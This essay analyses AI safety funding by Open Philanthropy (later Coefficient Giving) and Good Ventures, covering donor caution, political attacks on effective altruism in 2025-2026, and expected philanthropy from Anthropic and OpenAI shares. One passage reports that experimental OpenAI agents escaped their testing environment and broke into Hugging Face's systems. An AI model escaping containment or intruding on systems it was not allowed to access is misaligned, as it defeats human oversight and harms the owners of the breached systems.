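The Future of Life Institute later gave more. Its *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness and build community support for the message that nobody should build powerful AI before knowing how to keep it safe. The grant was modest for a funder that gave $26.7 million to other charities in 2025, according to its *2025 Audited Financial Statements*. It would have covered about six weeks of CAIP's budget.

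Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, complained that Open Philanthropy had given her "the runaround" because it wanted the AI company Anthropic to win. Her remark implies that she had sought its support, though she did not describe a formal refusal. She also thought that PauseAI US was better off with several funders, because it kept more control over its mission than charities funded entirely by Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. However, she gave this reason after trying to get money from Open Philanthropy.

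ControlAI wants governments to agree on an international ban on superintelligent AI. In 2026 its head, Andrea Miotti, argued that a budget of $50 million a year would greatly improve the chances of a ban within a few years, according to Pulse Augur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development*. ControlAI's actual budget may be much smaller. The $50 million target would fund about 31 organisations the size of CAIP, and is two and a half times the former CAIP staff member's estimate for all direct advocacy on AI safety.

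ControlAI's main source of money in 2025 was gifts, according to its entry in the German Bundestag's lobbying register. The entry lists no spending on lobbying in Germany from February to December of that year. These details don't show how much of the money came from small donors, or whether ControlAI wanted money from Good Ventures. ControlAI may have raised what it needed from people who shared its aims, in which case its finances would not be evidence of Good Ventures' caution.

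### Criticism of AI companies by Open Philanthropy's grantees

Elmore's charge that Open Philanthropy favoured Anthropic is a different explanation from concern for reputation. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal similarly suggested that many large AI safety funders could be reluctant to support groups that want to slow AI companies down, because they have investments in those companies or know people who do. The commenter was not confident that this had affected CAIP, and noted that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP and other groups that wanted to slow AI.

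Muehlhauser's public statements also count against the charge. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and that Open Philanthropy's grantees criticised them too rarely. He added that organisations Open Philanthropy had directed money to regularly supported policies that almost all of these companies seemed to oppose.

His list of staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies has 30 entries, excluding two journalists included by mistake, and 27 of them link to posts on the social network X. The others include an index of AI companies' safety practices, which several grantees helped grade, and an open letter supporting employees who warn about AI risks. Since most of the entries are individual remarks, the list is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy would pay for a campaign against those companies.

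Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had once been very nervous about criticism of AI companies but had relaxed, especially about criticism of OpenAI after the fight over its board. He believed that mixing praise and criticism of Anthropic was acceptable, but that telling the company to stop was still slightly risky. These were his impressions, and he did not name a grantee who had lost funding for criticising Anthropic.

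Muehlhauser thought superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He considered a lack of political will the greatest obstacle to reducing that danger, so he wanted people with the starkest views to argue them "loudly and repeatedly". He thought he differed from Yudkowsky mainly over how certain anyone could be, and much less over what was socially acceptable.

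His team instead spent most of its money on training people and producing basic knowledge about AI risk, because Open Philanthropy was uncertain which dangers mattered most and what would reduce them. A funder with these priorities would reject many campaign groups even if it did not care about publicity. Habryka suspected that the quieter policy work Muehlhauser admired had done more harm than good, partly because people doing it often could not be honest about their motives. He said he was not confident about this.

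Open Philanthropy recommended a significant grant from Good Ventures to one lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Like CAIP, it was a 501(c)(4) that worked on AI policy in Washington, so neither its legal form nor its lobbying automatically ruled out a grant. But it had a larger and more experienced team than CAIP, worked on present harms as well as catastrophic risks, and mostly supported more moderate laws. Any of these differences could explain why it got a grant and CAIP did not.

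Coefficient Giving now publishes only selected grants, according to a reply in *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, so an advocacy group could receive money in 2026 without appearing among its published grants. Dalva quoted Moskovitz as saying that budgets were "surging" that year in every category. If so, a lack of money would be a weaker excuse for refusing an advocacy group than it was in 2023. Coefficient Giving's chief executive openly favoured outside control over companies, saying in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

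### Which refusals trace back to reputation

Open Philanthropy's email to CAIP has the most direct link to reputation because it uses the word "sensitivities". But the sensitivities raised the standard for every 501(c)(4), while doubts about CAIP's ability decided whether it could meet that standard. Suppose, with invented scores, that a research charity needed 6 points out of 10 and a lobbying group needed 8. A lobbying group with 7 would fail only because of the higher standard, even though the funder could truthfully cite its weaknesses. A group with 5 would fail either way. Open Philanthropy did not give CAIP a score, so the email does not show whether CAIP would have met the lower standard.

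Another commenter, who worked in government relations, suggested that press coverage might have frightened CAIP's funders. Politico and others had linked advocacy groups to their donors, which made it riskier for well-known people to support work on federal policy. The commenter did not know whether this had affected any decision, and the timing counts against it, since Politico's series began in October 2023 and CAIP still raised money easily in 2024. Green-Lowe also thought that coverage of AI safety advocates had become friendlier while CAIP was operating. The change of government in January 2025 could have made donors nervous again, but none of the funders gave CAIP that reason.

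Elmore's complaint is consistent with concern for reputation, but she blamed loyalty to Anthropic. When another forum user took PauseAI US's money troubles as a sign that major funders were not keen on the group, she objected that it had many funders. The user withdrew the point and said that a funder's refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a narrow decision against a grant.

Inexperience more plausibly explains some refusals. A critic of Open Philanthropy had seen it try to restrain several efforts to explain AI risks to policymakers, on the grounds that the people involved were too inexperienced and could do harm. That objection fitted CAIP's founding team well, since they had no political background. The critic thought Open Philanthropy had made poor choices but had become less obstructive over time.

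Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years' experience of public advocacy, wanted to start a communications project on AI safety. According to Green-Lowe, Open Philanthropy negotiated with him for several weeks and then turned him down without a detailed explanation. He might have proposed a weak project, or a good one that Open Philanthropy considered too risky for its reputation.

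## Late 2024 to December 2026: political attacks, a partial reopening and new donors

Until late 2024, most of the pressure on AI safety's donors came from reporters and from people in and around effective altruism. After Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, politicians and an AI company joined in. They could call for investigations, send subpoenas or use tax law, so donors now faced legal risks as well as embarrassment.

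### A senator, a White House adviser and OpenAI's lawyers

Later that month, the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to the attorney general about foreign influence on US AI policy. He questioned whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. This law requires people who do certain political work in the United States on behalf of foreigners to declare it to the Justice Department. Open Philanthropy had long funded the centre, so an investigation could have extended to the donors.

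In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, or legal orders for documents or evidence, to several non-profits that had criticised the company, including Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, and the Midas Project, a small watchdog. OpenAI was in a court fight with Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. The groups denied that he was and accused the company of intimidation. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a group with a few staff may have to spend a large part of its budget on lawyers to answer a subpoena, and doing so could expose donors who had counted on privacy.

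In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning that it was trying to shape the rules to suit itself. AI safety charities often supported the same laws as Anthropic, so the accusation could easily extend to them and their funders.

None of these attacks is known to have made a large donor drop an AI safety group. Open Philanthropy was preparing for a longer political conflict. In March 2025 Berger wrote that he had not foreseen how strongly opponents of AI safety rules would organise. He thought the first version of a California bill had mobilised some thoughtful critics, and that the hostility of open-source developers had been damaging. Open Philanthropy was about to hire a director of government relations and two senior communications officers. Berger also wanted it to do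 more to "tell our own story" and to help its grantees with their communications.

Berger also said that Open Philanthropy had spent too little on technical AI safety research in 2024, when it committed roughly $50 million. He explained that it had struggled to hire senior staff, its earlier grants had produced disappointing results, and it had been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful. He did not cite nervousness, though an outsider might have, since Good Ventures' exits happened the same year.

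### What Good Ventures reopened in October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Berger added an update to the June 2024 announcement, saying that Good Ventures was now open to Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds research. It would also consider proposals in a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, a category whose limits had been unclear in 2024.

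Berger stated the change on digital minds without conditions, although Open Philanthropy had not decided which of its teams would handle the work or whether to invite applications. In the other areas, however, Good Ventures would judge proposals case by case until it had clearer rules. A conservative policy group could therefore apply with more hope than in 2024, but it still could not look up what Good Ventures would accept.

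Berger did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationalist community. The update did not quickly help Lightcone, which two months later was appealing for public support to survive.

Berger gave no reason for the change. He did not consider it huge, because Open Philanthropy could increasingly send such work to other donors. Good Ventures was widening what it would fund almost a year after Cruz wrote his letter and after OpenAI had begun sending subpoenas, which suggests that political attacks did not simply make it retreat.

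But funding conservative AI policy groups can also protect donors. It may win them allies in the governing party, and it gives them an answer to anyone who calls their giving partisan. This part of the reopening could therefore mean that donors had stopped worrying about their reputations or that they had begun to worry more about Republicans.

Digital minds research offers no such protection. In 2024 Moskovitz feared it would make people think of AI safety as a *Terminator* film. By October 2025, though, Good Ventures would no longer be the field's only large funder, because the Navigation Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview had begun inviting applications in May. Moskovitz had complained about being alone in supporting such areas, so the new funders may have made the subject easier for him to accept.

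It is hard to tell how much money followed. A small clue comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which Berger praised Forethought, MacAskill's research organisation, as an excellent place for macrostrategy, or work on how to prepare for a world with very powerful AI. He said Coefficient Giving could support such work "in some cases". In 2024 MacAskill had thought Forethought was unlikely to get money from Good Ventures because of the exits. Berger did not say whether Forethought had since received any money, or from which donor.

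### A new name and more donors

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its programmes became funds that other donors could join, and it offered free advice to anyone who wanted to give at least $250,000 a year. Naina Bajekal, its director of communications, wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing, and that others confused it with better-known organisations. She added that "open" had also referred to an unusual degree of transparency that the organisation had given up as it grew, such as publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert.

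Bajekal did not mention effective altruism or reputation. Open Philanthropy may still have chosen the new name partly to leave an awkward past behind, since Berger had planned in 2024 to seek some distance from the movement's brand. If so, it had little effect, because reporters writing about effective altruism in 2026 gave both names.

The growth in other donors' money supports Bajekal's explanation. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through Open Philanthropy in 2024, and this sum had more than doubled in 2025 by the time of the renaming, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Twelve partners had committed over $125 million to a fund against lead poisoning, and a fund for economic growth and scientific progress had started with $120 million.

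These donors made Good Ventures somewhat less dominant. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. Other donors gave over $200 million of that, which raised their share from about 15% to about 20%. The total also grew by more than half, and on these rounded figures Good Ventures' contribution rose from about $570 million to about $800 million, an increase at least as large as everything the other donors gave.

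These totals probably overstate the benefit to AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years on Open Philanthropy's advice, mostly for global health. Donations to the lead-exposure fund, for example, do not help AI policy groups that Good Ventures finds awkward to support.

The renaming also made caution harder to detect. The shared grants database is gone, and each fund now shows its own selection of featured grants. Each fund's page lists only the donors who agree to be named. These changes help donors who want to support a controversial group quietly, but outsiders cannot see which kinds of group have stopped receiving grants.

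### Faster spending in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Berger credited an open call for research proposals and a quicker approval process. The increase fits his earlier explanation that staffing had held spending back, since the research team gained a new leader in late 2024.

A few large grants could inflate such a figure. Semafor reported that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Even if the $157 million included that whole grant, the remaining $121 million would be more than two and a half times the 2024 total. But technical research was the least controversial part of AI safety, so a donor could triple spending on it while avoiding protest groups and lobbyists.

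Berger had also changed his mind about AI. He had once doubted that its risks were as important or as manageable as his colleagues thought. By March 2026 he was struck that people who expected very powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Such a change can lead a donor to take more risk even if he fears scandal as much as before. In the earlier example, a grant with a $2 million gain broke even at a 4% risk of scandal. If faster progress in AI doubled the gain, the grant would break even at 8%.

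Coefficient Giving was also examining the risks of its grants more closely. Its communications team doubled between the end of 2024 and early 2026. Coefficient Giving says the team's jobs include advising grantmakers on the risks of potential grants. This could make grantmakers more cautious, because every awkward proposal now has to get past public relations staff. It could also save good proposals if a specialist has time to show that the risk is small.

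In September 2026 Berger told Semafor, when discussing subjects such as shrimp welfare, "I think being weird is a cost." But he also thought it healthy for philanthropy to support causes that had a strong ethical argument but lacked majority support. He said the effective altruist label had taken "a lot of reputational hits", though he still shared the movement's goal and Coefficient Giving still funded much of its infrastructure. This position is more relaxed than the one Good Ventures took in June 2024, but Berger was speaking for Coefficient Giving as the adviser, not for the donors.

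Coefficient Giving was by then on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Most of the increase may be unrelated to AI. Coefficient had raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended global health charities from $175 million to $1 billion, and the extra $825 million would make up over four-fifths of the growth if it is all paid out that year. Berger had warned in March that AI spending might not rise dramatically in 2026, because helping to create new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than enlarging existing grants. So if AI spending is flat that year, fear of politicians will not be the only possible explanation.

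### The campaign of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development. In September the heads of several leading companies also called for a slower pace.

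The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, described a week in which the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a department under secretary, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Trump compared fears of AI to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his impeachments, and told the chief executive of Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax." Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, said organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher rules.

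Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in a wider effort to promote AI online. Attacks had also come earlier from outside government, including Pirate Wires' July essay *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), which named Moskovitz in its subheading.

A week after the Pentagon's post, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser, who did not work for the White House, wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the movement's founders. Amodei has said he is not a member.

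The memo's main target was Anthropic, but its author also linked the company to the donors' adviser through family ties. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy. The author called these connections "The Anthropic knot". Scribner, explaining the movement's influence on AI, cited Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Good Ventures could not change the marriage or the 2017 grant by refusing an application in 2026.

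The political operative who wrote the memo, with the president in mind, accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" and "possible machine minds over Americans". In the 2024 argument about embarrassing subjects, Habryka had said he would be very surprised if digital minds research caused embarrassment, while Moskovitz thought it could distort how people saw AI safety. Moskovitz's prediction now looks better, since the operative considered the subject embarrassing enough to include.

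But the memo also shows how little Good Ventures could gain by avoiding such subjects. Good Ventures had refused to fund digital minds research from June 2024 to October 2025 and had stopped funding work on invertebrates in 2024, yet the memo's author used both subjects. The author was attacking a movement and could use anything its members had written about, whoever had paid for it. The hostility was not confined to Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

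The campaign did not persuade most Americans that AI was safe. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggests that worry had grown since the attacks began. A single poll cannot show whether the attacks affected this worry, because the public had also heard about runaway AI agents and warnings from the companies' own leaders.

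In the poll, far more people shared donors' concern about AI than in 2022, so funding work on it should look less strange. But people can fear AI without liking the billionaires who pay for AI safety, and the officials who attacked effective altruism had more power over a foundation than the public did.

### How one article connected donors to an open letter

Critics traced AI safety campaigns to donors. For example, Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, that a network of charities, researchers and politicians had planned to turn the summer's events into public support for a slowdown.

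Wang began with the two non-profits that had helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards. Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016, worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, and was a senior adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

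The links may all be accurate, but they do not show that there was a plan. The chain runs from Coefficient Giving, as funder, to a forecasting charity, then to one of the charity's advisers, then to a separate organisation he helps to lead, and finally to the letter. None of this shows that Coefficient Giving paid for the letter or knew about it in advance. People who have worried about AI for ten years are likely to know each other and share funders, whether or not they coordinate.

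Wang also connected Hedley to Bankman-Fried, because the Future Fund had given Longview $17.9 million. The fund closed in 2022, two years before Hedley became a director at Longview. Wang's evidence about Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, was that he had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. The institute promotes technological progress, so his work there is weak evidence of a plot to slow technology down.

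This kind of article is close to what Moskovitz described in 2024, when he complained that a separate foundation had not protected him from blame for FTX. Such articles are almost impossible to prevent. Coefficient Giving would have to examine the other jobs of every adviser to every grantee, and even then it could not know which of them would organise a letter two years later. A donor could avoid such stories completely only by leaving AI safety.

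### The reported tax review

On 27 August 2026, the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of left-leaning organisations. Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock demanded an explanation in a letter (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden and Warnock Probe Political Targeting of Non-Profits By Trump Officials*, 2026). They repeated the newspaper's claims that people close to the Treasury secretary were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking exemptions and that officials wanted to finish much of the work before the midterm elections.

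Charities and foundations with this status, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, are largely exempt from income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts. A charity that lost the status could owe tax and would become much less attractive to donors. It could also lose its foundation grants, since many foundations give mainly to tax-exempt charities.

The senators' letter names the Open Society Foundations (founded by George Soros), the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. The newspaper also mentioned groups that officials considered "anti-corporate" or close to labour unions. No AI safety funder is known to be a target. The evidence for the plan is one newspaper's report, which the senators used but did not claim to have confirmed.

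The law bars senior members of the executive branch from asking the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), directly or indirectly, to audit a particular taxpayer. The penalty for a wilful violation is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. IRS staff who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. The law makes an exception for some written requests by the Treasury secretary that follow from a change in tax policy, and the senators asked whether he had relied on it. They also argued that the IRS may revoke an organisation's tax exemption for unlawful activity but not because the government dislikes its views. The head of the IRS had testified earlier in 2026 that the agency had never acted on the president's remarks about his opponents.

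Even a foundation that is not on the list may become more cautious. An audit can require staff time and legal fees even if the foundation wins, and the government had just named effective altruism as an enemy. Moskovitz had written in 2024 that he was anxious about retribution for his political work. If his anxiety grew in 2026, it would have been more reasonable than before, but he would have had less to gain from dropping particular AI grants. The newspaper's list suggests that officials were choosing organisations by their general politics, and Moskovitz's support for Democrats was already well known.

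### Donors after September

Neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz is known to have responded publicly to the September campaign. By contrast, more than 100 foundations had responded to earlier threats by signing a joint statement in September 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *100 Plus Foundations Stand United as White House Goes on the Attack* called the statement a broad show of solidarity.

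Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped to launch the movement and so is not a neutral witness, defended it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He argued that most people who knew what effective altruism stood for supported it, and that donors had sent $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. In November, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that the movement faced accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour.

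Moskovitz's silence fits his preference for "less is less" in public relations. It may also be ordinary prudence, since a reply would have given the administration a named billionaire to answer. It is not evidence that he cut any grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving had created a senior post, managing director of public policy, and given it to Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Watney oversees Coefficient Giving's work on US AI policy and its relations with government. It would have had little reason to hire him if it planned to leave AI policy.

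No large donor is known to have left an AI safety area because of the campaign. This is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2022, because Coefficient Giving no longer publishes a full list of grants, and only a few months had passed by December. Many grants run for a year or more, so a decision in October 2026 not to renew one might not become visible until well into 2027.

Donors also faced criticism from the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued that the movement's money increasingly went to other effective altruists. It also reported an uproar over Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm and had been convicted for her part in the fraud. Four years after FTX failed, one small organisation's hire could still revive the scandal for everyone around it. Good Ventures could not have prevented the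 hire either, since Manifund had reported no support from Open Philanthropy.

### Money from AI company shares

While politicians were attacking the existing donors, a much larger group of new ones was about to become rich. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, it would come to $37 billion. Berger rounded this to about $40 billion when he spoke to Semafor and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations.

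The figure is a projection for all causes and depends on share prices and how fast people spend. Even so, 2.5% of it would be $1 billion, more than six times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised 5% of its shares to a new fund a month before the listing. The table lists the main sources of new money.

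| Source | Size | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% of the company, or $75 billion at a value of $1.5 trillion | May help people whose work AI disrupts; no lobbying or political giving |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their shares | Personal pledges to give the money away |
| Anthropic's staff | Unknown; about half take part in a donation-matching scheme | Early staff could get three dollars from the company for each dollar they gave |
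| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, or about $130 billion | Includes AI resilience and treating disease |

The rule against lobbying would probably prevent Anthropic's fund from supporting an advocacy group like the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which existed to change the law. According to Wang, however, Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a 501(c)(4) whose money supports a political action committee. A company can be expected to support the laws it prefers, so an independent campaign for stricter laws would have to seek funding from Anthropic's founders or staff.

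Many of these people have thought about charity for a long time. KQED reports that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, got to know each other as doctoral students on a car trip they spent discussing which causes could do the most good. Some may be willing to fund unusual work. They also know that the effective altruist label can hurt their reputations. Daniela Amodei has said she does not identify with it, and Anthropic has been trying to distance itself somewhat from the movement.

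Opponents attacked the new giving before most of it had begun. After Anthropic announced its fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post by Dario Amodei about his donations. Amodei had argued that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Charities that compare health programmes have to make such judgments, which sound terrible out of context. Donors who learn that opponents can use a sixteen-year-old post against them may become as guarded as Moskovitz.

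### Whether more donors mean less caution

In his March 2026 letter, Berger wrote that he expected growth and work with more donors to bring Coefficient Giving a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation toward increased risk aversion". He wanted to keep making bets that might seem weird, and planned to give staff more autonomy and shorten investigations for lower-risk grants. Shorter investigations would help controversial groups only indirectly, by freeing staff time, because grants to those groups would still need the full investigation.

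Whether having more donors makes a controversial grant more likely to be funded depends on how they decide. Coefficient Giving offers some donors a list of grants to choose from individually, and others a fund that pools their money. Suppose five donors each have a 30% chance of accepting a controversial grant, and they decide independently. If each chooses from a list, the chance that at least one accepts is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30% for a single donor. If they share a fund and any of them can block the grant, the chance that all five accept is about 0.2% (0.3⁵).

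Coefficient Giving's contributors do not have such a veto. Berger wrote in 2025 that pooled funds let programme officers decide quickly, which should help a proposal that would otherwise wait for a busy donor. An officer may still avoid a grant that could drive away one of the larger contributors, which has a little of the effect of a veto. The same kind of anticipation shaped some decisions at Open Philanthropy when it had one main donor, but officers now have to guess the preferences of several people.

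The calculation for the list also assumes that donors decide independently. If all five hold Anthropic shares, read the same hostile articles and ask the same adviser, they may all refuse together, and the chance of funding falls back towards 30%. A fall in AI shares would also shrink their wealth together, and could reduce the pledges of hundreds of new donors at once. AI safety charities had a similar funding problem in 2022, when cryptocurrency and Meta shares both fell.

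Donors who own AI companies also have a conflict of interest. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to these companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of them is coming to depend on their share prices. Suppose a founder holds $10 billion of shares and has pledged 80% to charity. A strict safety law that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the founder $200 million and the charities $800 million, so even an unselfish founder would have a reason to dislike it. The conflict does not always decide what people fund. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic and still supported groups that wanted to slow the company down. Redwood, with its grant from Coefficient Giving, helped to analyse the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had invited it to, so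 a harder test would be whether Anthropic's shareholders pay for an investigation that Anthropic does not want.

Anthropic's staff may be a better prospect for controversial groups than the founders or the corporate fund. Berger described Anthropic's donors as a "bunch of individuals", and most of them are unknown to the public. An employee with $10 million to give could have kept CAIP running for six years at $1.6 million a year. The employee would have no billion-dollar programme of malaria and farm animal grants to protect, and reporters would have much less reason to write about the gift. But someone working full-time at an AI company has little time to investigate lobbying groups, and would probably ask an adviser such as Coefficient Giving or Longview, both of which had turned CAIP down.
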